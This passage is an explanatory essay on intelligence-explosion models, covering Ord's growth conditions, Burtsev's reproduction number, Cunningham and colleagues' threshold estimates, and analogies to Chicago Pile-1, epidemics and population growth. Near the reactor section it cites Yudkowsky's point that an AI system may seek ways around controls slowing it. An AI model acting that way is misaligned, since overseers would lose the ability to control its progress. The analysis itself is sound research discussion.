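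The ceiling in the final phase could be lower than the highest level any mind could reach, and Ord lists several possible reasons. Silicon chips might fall far short of what physics allows, and neural networks might fall far short of the best possible way to use those chips. Training data leaves out much of what people know, especially knowledge that is hard to put into words. An explosion could also stall early because of a weakness in the AI that started it. Two explosions could therefore end at very different levels, and the resulting AI need not be close to perfectly rational or all-knowing.

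### Why measurements can't confirm or rule out a singularity

The blow-up condition depends on f(A) at every level from the starting point to infinity, and the Zeno condition depends on the length of every future cycle. Measurements cover only the levels AI has already reached. Ord concludes that nobody can confirm or rule out a singularity from measurements over a finite period without strong assumptions about the form of the curve.

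For example, suppose that dA/dt = A in one world, so that A grows exponentially forever. In another, dA/dt = A until A reaches 1,000, and dA/dt = A²/1,000 from then on. Starting from 1, both curves reach 1,000 at about t = 6.9. Even perfect measurements up to that point would be identical in both worlds. One time unit later, A is about 2,700 in the first world and infinite in the second. Growth can also be proportional to A² for a long time and then become exponential.

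A rising growth rate can also mislead people, because it doesn't always lead to a singularity. Ord imagines some measure of intelligence, A, growing by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the month after that. If the monthly growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, A grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), where t is in months. A increases more than a thousandfold in the first year and about three-trillionfold in two years, but it is still finite on every date. Anyone using dA/dt = kA^p would nevertheless infer from the rising rate that p is above 1 and that a singularity is coming.

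Estimates of r, the returns to research effort, have the same limitation. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for three fields of AI were above 1, which would mean a singularity if the research equation held at every level of A. Ord treats estimates above 1 as evidence for an explosion and estimates below 1 as evidence against it, but says this evidence is limited because the estimates are noisy and close to 1, where a small difference changes the outcome completely. He suggests also looking at whether the returns are rising or falling, and at how quickly and how far the generation time could shrink. He proposes requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for main training and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

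This is a serious problem for predicting a singularity but a smaller one for predicting the next year or two, because a short forecast only needs the measured pattern to hold slightly beyond the range of the data. The main danger is that the pattern itself changes, as in the world where growth changes at 1,000. This could happen when AI takes over the last tasks that people do, or when it runs out of some input that used to be plentiful.

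Fluid dynamics shows how hard the question can be even for people who know the exact equations. In a flowing liquid, stretching a thread of spinning fluid makes it spin faster, and faster spin can cause more stretching. Hou (2009), in *Blow-up or no blow-up?*, explains that this feedback appears to grow with the square of the spin, like f(A) = A². But in simulations of one promising case, without friction, the feedback weakened to something like A log A, and the fluid passed the predicted blow-up time without blowing up. Tao (2014), in *Finite time blowup for an averaged three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equation*, modified the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations for fluids with friction. The modified version kept the general form and energy law of the original but did blow up, so those features alone can't prove that the real equations don't blow up. In September 2026, 10,000 AI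 agents at OpenAI found a blow-up in the real equations, using an outside force acting on the fluid, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). In November, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with heavy AI assistance, proved that blow-up can happen without an outside force, as Tao (2026) reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Mathematicians had known about the feedback for decades, but the answer depended on the details of the equations and on how the fluid started out, and nobody has the exact equations for AI research.

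### Measures that reach infinity harmlessly

A measure of AI can also become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. Ord gives the example of the mean time between failures, the average time a system runs before it goes wrong. Suppose an AI system starts by making one mistake an hour, and its error rate falls linearly to zero at t = 1. Its mean time between failures is then 1/(1 − t) hours, which solves dA/dt = A² and becomes infinite at t = 1. The only change at that point is that the system stops making mistakes on tasks of that kind.

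Physicists met this problem in Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole, which contained a singularity at the event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can escape. They took decades to establish that this singularity came from Schwarzschild's choice of coordinates and that a better choice removes it. The description also contains a singularity at the centre, which no change of coordinates can remove.

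The same caution applies to METR's time horizon, which has been growing exponentially or perhaps faster. Ord points out that it resembles a mean time between failures. An AI system with an infinite time horizon could do the kinds of task in METR's tests with perfect reliability, however long they were. But it might still be worse than people at learning from experience, learning from few examples or coming up with original ideas, and another system might do much harder tasks with far less computing power. A longer time horizon also doesn't necessarily make the self-improvement loop run faster, because it measures how long a task AI can handle, not how quickly AI does it.

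An infinity like this cannot occur on a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers. A narrow measure can also go to infinity while a broader one stays finite, because the broader one includes abilities the narrow one leaves out.

Computational efficiency, which economists commonly use as A in their models, may be a narrow measure in this sense. If efficiency became infinite, a company could run unlimited AI researchers on a single chip. But much of AI's recent progress has come from training on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and Ord suspects that unlimited computing power might not produce great ability in areas without such checks. He calls growth in efficiency alone a "labour explosion", because it supplies more AI workers without making any of them smarter. A labour explosion is probably a lower limit on what could happen, since an AI that could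 improve its efficiency could also choose to work on its intelligence.

### The danger of a tenfold speed-up

A slower or gentler curve isn't necessarily safe. Ord warns that self-improvement could be dangerous even if it only made progress ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve. If A(t) describes progress by human researchers alone, the faster version is A(10t), and each year brings what would have been a decade of progress. A(10t) has a singularity only if A(t) has one, and if A(t) is a straight line, A(10t) is too.

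Solomonoff illustrated what a much larger speed-up might be like by asking readers to imagine that inventions and discoveries of the previous hundred years, including relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers, had all arrived in a single year. He added that people had had many years to decide how to use nuclear energy and had still not done it well.

Ord worries that AI capabilities would probably speed up more than the work that makes them safe, such as safety research, careful decisions within companies and society's ability to respond. Each new model would be a larger jump from the last, leaving less opportunity to learn from the problems of moderately powerful systems. At ten times today's speed, a company six months behind the leader would be behind by what now takes five years of progress, making it more likely that a single company would end up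 far ahead of everyone else.

The time each cycle takes also constrains a tenfold speed-up. Each cycle would have to take a tenth as long or achieve as much as ten cycles did before. If a cycle takes six months now, the first option means finishing all the training, testing and experiments in about 18 days. That may be impossible, but a singularity would require far more, because the cycles would have to shrink from days to seconds and then keep shrinking.

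## The comparison with nuclear chain reactions and epidemics

The early growth of a chain reaction or an epidemic depends on the generation time and on the average number of new events each event causes, such as the number of people each infected person infects. The process grows if that number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Writers have compared thinking machines with nuclear reactors since 1950, and two papers from 2026 work out a similar threshold for AI research.

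### Turing's supercritical minds

Turing (1950) made the comparison while discussing the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can only do what people tell it to do. Someone might put an idea into a machine, which would respond briefly and then go quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. Turing also compared the idea to a neutron entering an atomic pile, the early name for a nuclear reactor, from outside. The disturbance it causes dies away in a small pile but grows in a large enough one until it destroys the pile.

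Turing thought most human minds are "subcritical", meaning that an idea presented to one produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. A few are supercritical and may turn one idea into a whole theory. He asked whether people could make a supercritical machine.

In Turing's comparison, ideas multiply within a single mind. A supercritical machine could produce endless ideas without getting any better at producing them, so Turing's question differs from Good's later claim about machines that design better machines. Turing said the passage wasn't a convincing argument and described it as one of his "recitations tending to produce belief".

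### What a multiplication factor does

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. Suppose a pile starts with 1,000 neutrons and k stays constant:

| Generation | k = 0.9 | k = 1.0 | k = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 349 | 1,000 | 2,594 |
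| 25 | 72 | 1,000 | 10,835 |
| 50 | 5 | 1,000 | 117,391 |

A pile with k below 1 can still contain many neutrons if an outside source keeps adding them. If the source adds 100 per generation, the number of neutrons settles at 100/(1 − k), which is 1,000 when k is 0.9 and 10,000 when k is 0.99. The pile amplifies the source more as k approaches 1, and once k reaches 1, the number keeps rising.

A chain reaction with a constant k has a growth exponent, p, of 1, so it is a mathematically linear process. This is true even of a nuclear explosion, where Yudkowsky puts k at around 2.3, as long as k stays constant. The comparison therefore supports the idea of a sharp threshold, but not of faster-than-exponential growth beyond it.

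An epidemic begins in the same way and becomes nonlinear as people become immune. Suppose each infected person infects two others when no one is immune. Once half the population is immune, each infects only one other on average, and the number of people infected at any one time then starts to fall. But those already infected still infect others, and in the simplest model about 80 percent of the population eventually catches the disease.

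### The 1942 reactor

Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) draws a lesson about AI from the first nuclear reactor, Chicago Pile-1, which Enrico Fermi's team built from uranium and graphite at the University of Chicago. On December 2, 1942, the team gradually pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod. After each step the neutron count rose and then levelled off, until one last pull raised k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, to 1.0006. The count then doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, increasing about 16,000-fold.

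Yudkowsky compares a k of 0.9994 with a k of 1.0006. The two values differ by about 0.12 percent, but the neutron count levels off at the first and keeps climbing at the second. Fermi had calculated that the pile would reach the threshold between its 56th and 57th layers. Someone who assumed that 57 layers would behave much like 56 could have caused a disaster.

How fast the reaction grows depends on the length of a generation as well as on k. With k at 1.0006, the count takes about 1,160 generations to double. Since it doubled in two minutes, an average generation must have lasted about a tenth of a second. Most neutrons take far less time than that, but about 0.6 percent are "delayed neutrons", which come from the later breakdown of fission products, often more than a second after the atom splits. The reaction could not sustain itself without them, because k for the other, "prompt" neutrons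 was only 0.9946.

Yudkowsky notes that if prompt neutrons alone had given the pile a k of 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. A millionfold increase would then have taken two seconds, compared with forty minutes at the actual rate. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the United States Government's official account of the atomic bomb project, describes much slower growth, with the count taking about four hours to double when a control rod was one centimetre beyond the critical position.

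A reactor therefore has two thresholds. The reaction starts to grow when k passes 1, and grows extremely fast once k for prompt neutrons passes 1. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the gap between them at about 0.65 percent.

AI development also has fast feedback through a model's supporting software and slow feedback through main training and new chips. If the fast feedback became strong enough to sustain growth by itself, progress could speed up sharply after only a small increase in the total feedback. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that even then, capability would reach infinity at a finite date only if the feedback cycles kept shrinking towards zero length.

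In the 2008 essay, Yudkowsky called the comparison "inexact" and pointed out that nobody can apply the same software improvement to the same line of code over and over. In his 2013 paper he added that he intended no argument by analogy. A reader of the essay fairly objected that Fermi had a powerful model that made a precise prediction, whereas Yudkowsky offered general warnings about surprises. The Fermi story shows that a regular process can change its behaviour abruptly at a threshold, but we need a model of AI research to find out whether AI research has a threshold too.

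### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, supplies such a model. He measures AI's research capability, x, by how much the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks has fallen, on a logarithmic scale. He then asks what happens to a small extra gain in capability. The answer depends on three quantities:

- The recursive gain, a, is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research.
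- The operational closure, χ (chi), is the fraction of that potential gain that survives testing, training and deployment and reaches the next system.
- The frontier hardness, σ (sigma), is how quickly further progress gets harder as capability rises. It has nothing to do with the elasticity of substitution, which economists also write as σ.

The recursive reproduction number is

R_AI = χa/σ

For example, suppose a small improvement makes research 6 percent more productive, half of this benefit reaches the next system, and the improvement makes further progress 2 percent harder. Then R_AI is 0.5 × 6/2 = 1.5, and the extra gain leads to larger gains later. If only a quarter of the benefit reached the next system, R_AI would be 0.75 and the effect would fade.

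χ can be high even when people still do much of the work, as long as they check and adopt the AI's contributions efficiently. A fully autonomous system can have a low χ if its results keep failing tests. R_AI could therefore pass 1 before full automation, or stay below 1 after it.

Because x is logarithmic, an R_AI above 1 means that the percentage growth rate of AI's efficiency is rising. Growth is then faster than exponential, unlike the exponential growth in a reactor when k is above 1. If AI did all the research and the exponents in the research equation stayed constant, R_AI would equal r, the returns to research effort.

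### Why fast progress doesn't reveal the threshold

Imagine two identical AI projects, except that one has a small lead, ξ (xi). If better AI helps research immediately, Burtsev's model gives

dξ/dt = v(χa − σ)ξ

where v is the current pace of progress. The lead grows if χa is larger than σ and shrinks if it is smaller. Spending more money or hiring more researchers raises v, which makes the lead grow or shrink faster but doesn't change which of the two happens.

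Suppose one laboratory has χa = 3 and σ = 2, so R_AI is 1.5, and its capability rises by 0.1 a year. Any extra gain then grows by about 10 percent a year. A richer laboratory has χa = 1.5 and the same σ, so R_AI is 0.75, but its capability rises by 0.4 a year. It progresses four times as fast, yet any extra gain fades by about 20 percent a year. Rapid progress is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for R_AI to exceed 1.

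AI research differs from most epidemics because human researchers and investors keep adding effort from outside, like a constant stream of infected visitors to a country. Without such visitors, a sustained rise in infections shows that each case is causing more than one new case. AI progress, by contrast, can be fast even when the feedback is weak. It can also be slow after the feedback has passed the threshold, just as Chicago Pile-1 produced at most about half a watt on the day it first sustained its own reaction.

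The delay before better AI helps research also limits amplification, because an extra gain can grow by at most a factor of R_AI per cycle, however fast research becomes. If R_AI is 1.5 and each cycle lasts six months, the gain takes at least ten months to double.

### How rising difficulty ends the acceleration

Burtsev expects an acceleration of this kind to end if research approaches some limit. He puts current capability at 0 and the limit of today's methods at 1, and assumes a frontier hardness of

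σ = 2/(1 − x)

Hardness is 2 at the start, 4 halfway to the limit and 20 when x reaches 0.9. If χa stays at 6, R_AI falls from 3 to 1.5 and then to 0.3. It falls because the remaining improvements are harder to find, even though the AI is no worse at research.

An epidemic similarly slows down as it runs out of people to infect. A new variant that evades immunity can restart it, and in Burtsev's model a scientific breakthrough can raise the limit and push R_AI back above 1. AI progress might therefore accelerate in several separate bursts. The model can't predict how many, because it doesn't include the rate at which breakthroughs happen.

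### Scenarios that cut 72 years to less than half a year

Burtsev uses the model to simulate the time from artificial general intelligence (AGI) to artificial superintelligence (ASI). He sets the AGI threshold halfway to the limit, at x = 0.5, and the ASI threshold at x = 0.8. Each cycle has a delay of six months. The scenarios differ only in the recursive gain, a. His formulas give the highest values of R_AI.

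| Scenario | a | Highest R_AI | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Weakly supercritical | 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. Existing data don't determine the value of a, and Burtsev chose its values to produce different kinds of behaviour. He also made assumptions about how quickly difficulty rises and how χ changes with capability.

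The 72-year gap depends on where he placed the thresholds. Without feedback, his model reaches capability x after 24x/(1 − x) years. Placing ASI at 0.7 instead of 0.8 would shorten the gap to 32 years, even without feedback. The figure of 24 years comes from expert surveys that put AGI around 2050. But those experts may already have allowed for AI speeding up its own development. If so, using their estimate as the no-feedback case counts some of the feedback twice.

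The weakly supercritical scenario is the most informative because it shows that whether R_AI exceeds 1 may matter little. R_AI is above 1 only while x is between about 0.11 and 0.30, and it is below 1 for the whole period between AGI and ASI. That period still shrinks from 72 years to about 12, because the earlier feedback has already made research much more productive.

### Laboratories that cross the threshold together

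Several laboratories together can also exceed 1 even if each is below 1 alone. Suppose that an extra gain at one of two laboratories leads to 0.7 of a gain at that laboratory in the next cycle and 0.4 at the other, perhaps through published research or shared tools. Each laboratory's gains would fade if it worked alone, but across the two laboratories a gain of 1 becomes 1.1, then 1.21, and keeps growing. A disease can spread between two towns in the same way if each infected person infects, on average, 0.7 people in their own town and 0.4 in the other.

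As in the linked model of software and hardware, a group of any number of laboratories crosses the threshold when the dominant eigenvalue of the table of effects exceeds 1. Someone who measured each laboratory separately could miss this.

Burtsev simulates three ways of organising AI research. In an open system, where every laboratory is below 1 but they share a lot, the gap between AGI and ASI is about 2.8 years. With closed laboratories it is 6.1 years, even though they put in 25 percent more effort. In a global competition with 50 percent more effort than the open system, AGI arrives earliest of the three, but the gap is about 4.4 years. These results don't isolate the effect of openness, because the scenarios also differ in effort and the length of the delay. He invented all of these inputs too.

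### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues independently arrived at a similar threshold and tried to quantify it with real numbers. They ask when AI's own contribution would speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. In a note for METR, two of them explain that they avoided "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people use it for any feedback and others only for feedback strong enough to cause super-exponential growth.

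Their condition multiplies three quantities:

returns to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to software efficiency > 1

They set the returns to research at 1. For the last quantity they use 6.5, based on how scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise with training compute. At that rate, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The middle quantity must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which is why they require each point on the index to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent.

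The estimate of the actual gain, about 9 percent per point, comes from comparing two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. If AI now makes them four times as productive, as Anthropic's engineers reported, the middle quantity is (ln 4)/16, or 0.087. Multiplying this by 6.5 gives 0.56, the closest thing AI research has to a measured reproduction number.

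Modest changes to the inputs move this result a long way:

| Assumption about AI's effect on research | Result |
|---|---|
| Twice the productivity, returns to research of 1 | 0.28 |
| Four times the productivity, returns of 1 | 0.56 |
| Four times the productivity, all of it gained in the last 8 points, returns of 1 | 1.1 |
| Four times the productivity, returns of 2.1 | 1.2 |

A twofold productivity gain is the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers. Engineers' productivity gains also overstate the effect on research, because labour is only one input to research. For both reasons, the result is probably below 0.56.

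The third row is evidence in the other direction. An average over 16 points could hide a recent crossing of the threshold if most of the benefit came from the newest models. Chan and colleagues, citing Cunningham and colleagues, conclude that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

Spending offers another way to estimate the middle quantity. If a company spends its research budget efficiently, the share that goes to running AI researchers indicates how much they contribute. Cunningham and colleagues multiply that share by a number between 0.15 and 0.3, which represents the value of better AI relative to more AI. For the product to reach 0.15, a company would have to spend between half and all of its research budget on running AI researchers, depending on that number.

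No company publishes this share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must therefore have started below 1 percent, and it could still be well below half. The estimates behind the 0.15 to 0.3 range date from 2023, so this calculation is no more reliable than the one based on surveys. In the METR note, the two co-authors call the paper's calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They consider the effect of better AI on the pace of software progress the most uncertain link.

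### What the physicists could measure

Fermi's team had much better information. According to the United States Government's report, they had tested the pile's three main combinations of uranium and graphite separately, and estimated multiplication factors of 1.03, 1.04 and 1.07 for unlimited amounts of each. Other physicists had measured the delayed neutrons and given the results in a report dated May 15, 1942, more than six months before the reactor ran.

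These advance measurements were not accurate enough alone. The pile became critical at only three-quarters of the height in the most cautious estimates. The team avoided an accident because they kept measuring during construction. Every night they left indium foil near the centre of the pile, and measured how radioactive it had become the next morning. This activity rises towards infinity as k approaches 1, which makes it hard to extrapolate. So they plotted a quantity that falls to zero at the threshold, and extended the line to predict the layer at which the pile would become critical.

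The physicists could distinguish a reactor just below 1 from one just above it. AI research has no comparable measurement. The estimate of 0.56 depends on a survey of one company's staff, and reasonable changes to the assumptions give values from 0.28 to 1.2. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* concedes that nobody can model AI a fraction as well as Fermi understood chain reactions. Its fictional scientist argues that people should worry more when they don't know where a threshold lies. That is a good reason for caution, but the same uncertainty makes it hard to argue that AI research is close to the threshold.

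AI's number would also be harder to extrapolate than the reactor's. Neutrons are all alike, so a measurement on one day was a good guide to the next, but improvements to AI differ, and some may not contribute to further improvement. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow ability to make AI software more efficient from the broad abilities that matter to the economy. The narrow ability could accelerate on its own because the feedback loop doesn't require the broad ones.

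AI could also be harder to control than a reactor. As Yudkowsky points out, uranium bricks don't push a control rod back out, but an AI system, or a company using one, may look for ways around whatever is slowing it down. If it finds one, an estimate made while some input was scarce could be too low.

AI companies could still copy part of the physicists' method. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial to measure how much extra capability helps researchers. A company could give some of its research teams a new model, leave the others with the previous one, and compare how much they achieve. If it repeated the trial with every new model, it could see whether the gain per point was rising towards 15 percent before the gain reached that level.

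## The comparison with population and city growth

A chain reaction with a constant multiplication factor grows only exponentially, so it can't model the faster growth that many people expect from self-improving AI. Human population is a closer match. For centuries its percentage growth rate tended to rise as the population rose, and in 1960 three researchers at the University of Illinois calculated that the population would become infinite in 2026. If that pattern was real, the population was heading for a singularity long before AI existed.

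### The doomsday equation

Biologists usually assume that a population grows more slowly as it gets crowded, because its members compete for food and become easier prey. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, suggested that people are different because they can communicate. They form coalitions, until humanity as a whole is in effect one player in a game against nature. A larger population makes a stronger coalition, which protects its members better and improves their living conditions. The percentage growth rate therefore rises with the population, N:

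dN/dt = aN^(1 + 1/k)

This is the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p with p = 1 + 1/k, although k means something different here. The solution is

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

where t₀ is the date on which N becomes infinite. The three researchers called it "doomsday". To find its value, they searched the literature and collected 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ, leaving out any that seemed to repeat another source. The best fit gave:

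- t₀ = 2026.87, plus or minus 5.50 years
- K = 179 billion, plus or minus 14 billion
- k = 0.990, plus or minus 0.009

Since k is almost 1, p is almost 2. This kind of growth is called hyperbolic. The population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left, so each doubling takes about half of the remaining time. In 1960, with 67 years left, the next doubling would take about 34 years. Shendruk (2026) calculates in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that by the end of 2025 the population would be doubling every six months.

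The decimal .87 falls in mid-November, and November 13 was von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that the exact day was a joke (*Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, 2026). The error range for the predicted date runs from 2021 to 2032.

The paper contains other jokes. Von Foerster and colleagues ran the equation backwards and calculated that the first human lived 200 billion years ago, about eight times the age of the universe as astronomers then estimated it. They argued that technology had always kept people fed and would go on doing so, and that our great-great-grandchildren would therefore be "squeezed to death" instead of starving. But they were serious about population growth. They meant the date to follow only if nothing changed, and they proposed a "peoplo-stat", a way of holding the population constant by reducing the average family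 to just over two children. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster, who wanted people to act before the planet's limits forced them to.

### How the prediction turned out

The table compares the equation with population estimates that the economist Michael Kremer later compiled in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). For the 2025 population, it uses a value between the World Bank's 8.06 billion for 2023 and the 8.3 billion for October 2026 given in DeGeurin's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026).

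| Year | Equation (millions) | Estimated population (millions) | Error of the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 170 | 44% too low |
| 1000 | 187 | 265 | 29% too low |
| 1500 | 362 | 425 | 15% too low |
| 1800 | 833 | 900 | 7% too low |
| 1960 | 2,792 | 3,019 | 8% too low |
| 1990 | 5,033 | 5,333 | 6% too low |
| Start of 2025 | 96,300 | about 8,200 | almost 12 times too high |

For thirty years after publication, the equation's predictions were accurate or, if anything, too low. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby, who has collected the literature on the paper, published an article titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the population was also ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. At about that time the predicted population overtook the real one, and it then rose far above it.

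The equation's fit to the distant past is less impressive than it looked in 1960. Von Foerster and colleagues reported a typical error of 7 percent against the 24 estimates they had found. Compared with Kremer's figures, the equation underestimates the population in the year 1 by almost half.

The equation required average population growth of 1.6 percent a year in the 1960s, 1.9 percent in the 1970s and 2.4 percent in the 1980s. In Kremer's figures, actual growth was 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8 percent. So growth had stopped following the equation's pattern by the 1970s, but this wasn't visible in the total for another twenty years because the population had earlier been ahead of the equation.

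By November 13, 2026, many governments were worried about too few births. Shendruk puts the global birth rate at roughly half its 1960 level. Cohen says the prediction failed because von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". Even if doomsday were at the far end of the error range, in 2032, and the formula's other two numbers stayed the same, there should have been about 33 billion people by November 2026.

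The equation would have failed even if nobody had wanted a smaller family. By mid-2025 it required the population to double in less than nine months, so every woman and girl on Earth would have had to bear at least twins.

### When hyperbolic growth began and ended

If a population N grows hyperbolically, a plot of 1/N against time is a straight line that falls to zero at the singularity. Fermi's team used the same method when they plotted a quantity that would fall to zero as their reactor became critical. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) plots 1/N from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and finds a straight line for only about three centuries.

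| Period | Growth | Date of singularity if the pattern had continued |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 3000 BCE | Exponential, nearly tripling every 2,800 years | None |
| 3000 BCE to 1700 | Faster than exponential | 3130 |
| 1700 to 2000 | Hyperbolic | 2030 |
| After 2000 | Slowing towards a peak | None |

Von Foerster and colleagues claimed that Elizabeth I of England could have predicted doomsday to within 110 years, given the equation and the evidence of her time. Yakovenko's fit makes this doubtful, because growth became about four times as fast around 1700, and someone who extended the earlier curve would have been wrong by about 1,100 years. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, because carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose in step with the population from then until about 2000.

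He also suggests why the curve had to bend. His "growth time" is how long the population would take to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) at its current percentage growth rate. In hyperbolic growth, the growth time equals the time left until the singularity. It was about 300 years three centuries ago and 200 years two centuries ago. Yakovenko thinks it can't fall much below a human lifetime, and in his fit it never drops below 64 years. This resembles Ord's argument that a shortest possible cycle rules out a singularity. Yakovenko's argument gives a reason to expect some limit but doesn't explain why couples had fewer children.

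Yakovenko expects the population to peak at 8.23 billion in 2030, whereas the United Nations expects a peak in the mid-2080s. His forecast should be treated with some of the same caution as the 1960 one, because he too fitted a curve to past totals and extended it. The population had already reached about 8.3 billion by October 2026, above his predicted peak, although the World Bank data he used run slightly lower than the United Nations figures.

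### More people, more inventors

Kremer supplied an economic mechanism for the acceleration. He assumed that better technology lets the same land support more people, and that the population grows until income per person falls back to its old level. He also assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something. An invention costs no more to make if a billion people use it than if a thousand do, so a larger population improves its technology faster. If the growth rate of technology is proportional to population, and population keeps up with technology, then

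dN/dt = cN²

which again makes the population infinite at a finite date.

Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years. Population grew by less than 0.001 percent a year before 10,000 BCE, 0.037 percent from then until the year 1, and 0.073 percent from then until 1600. Across the whole series, annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people.

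His second test is more persuasive because it bears on the mechanism and not just on the shape of the curve. Around 10,000 BCE, rising seas cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from one another. If larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have developed more technology. By 1500, the regions' technological levels matched their exact order of size. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, with their cities and calendars. Australia's people were hunters and gatherers, and Tasmania lacked even some of mainland Australia's tools, including the boomerang. On Flinders Island, people had died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. If size made no difference, the chance of this order would be 1 in 120. But five regions are a small sample, and they also differed in climate, land quality and other ways.

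The full version of Kremer's model has no population singularity. People can't multiply without limit in a single generation, so technology eventually improves faster than the population can grow, and incomes rise. Above a certain income, people have fewer children and population growth slows. This matches what happened better than von Foerster's explanation based on coalitions. But Kremer published the model more than twenty years after the growth rate had peaked, so it didn't predict the slowdown.

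### Fits to economies and stock markets

Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, looked for the same pattern in world population and economic output since the year 0, the Dow Jones index extended back to 1790, and several other stock indices. All had grown faster than exponentially. Johansen and Sornette concluded that population and the economy were heading for a singularity at the same time, around 2052, give or take ten years.

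The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the series are not independent. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), the output figures came from the economist Bradford DeLong, who built his long-run estimates on Kremer's population data. If population accelerates, output calculated partly from population will tend to accelerate too.

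The date is also poorly determined, since the population data can't distinguish 2030 from 2078. Johansen and Sornette got 2078 when they fitted a simple curve to population without fixing the date in advance. The two main American stock indices gave 2067 and 2068. A more elaborate model that added oscillations around the trend gave 2052. When they instead fixed the date for population at 2030, 2040 or 2050, each choice captured the recent acceleration, because a steeper exponent can offset a later date.

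Johansen and Sornette took the singularity as a sign of a coming change of regime, not as a forecast of infinite population or wealth. They thought the change had probably begun, since population growth had peaked in 1970, about 80 years before their date for the singularity. They called the change abrupt because 80 years is only 4 percent of the period they studied, though it is also as long as a human lifetime.

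### Cities and the need for faster innovation

Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and colleagues found a similar feedback in cities in 2007. A city's output, wages, patents, crime and disease increase faster than its population, according to *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*. Its roads, cables and petrol stations increase more slowly than its population. If output is proportional to N^β, where N is population and β is 1.15, a city with twice as many people produces about 2.2 times as much.

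To turn this into a theory of growth, Bettencourt, West and colleagues supposed that a city uses its output to maintain itself and spends the rest on growing:

dN/dt = bN^β − cN

The first term represents output and the second represents upkeep. If β is above 1, a city below a certain size shrinks, and a city above that size grows to infinity at a finite date. Since resources are limited, a real city would stagnate or collapse before that date. It can avoid this if a major innovation changes the conditions and starts a new cycle of growth. But larger cities approach the singularity sooner, so the time between innovations has to keep getting shorter.

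For a city far above the threshold, the time left before the singularity in population is roughly proportional to N^(1 − β). With β at 1.15, each doubling of the population shortens that time by about 10 percent. If the city needs one innovation per doubling, each interval between innovations is also about 10 percent shorter than the one before. Like the shrinking cycles in Ord's theorem, these intervals add up to a finite time. Innovation could therefore keep postponing the singularity only if infinitely many innovations arrived before a finite date, so in practice growth would have to slow down.

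The theory also uses differences between cities at one time to infer how a single city grows. Swedish data cast doubt on this. *Scaling trajectories of cities* estimates that wages rise 9.4 percent when a city doubles in size, compared with 3.9 percent when the estimate comes from comparing cities of different sizes. The extra growth was also unreliable in areas with fewer than 75,000 people. *Urban scaling laws arise from within-city inequalities* attributes between 36 and 80 percent of the big-city advantage to people at the extreme top of the distribution, such as the most productive workers and inventors. Larger cities do seem to have an advantage, but cities don't all follow the same growth curve.

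Cities also grow by attracting people from elsewhere, which the world as a whole can't do. Yakovenko notes that West later applied the city equation to global population, but the data don't fit the equation's threshold, because humanity kept growing through thousands of years when its population was tiny.

### Why a good fit was not enough

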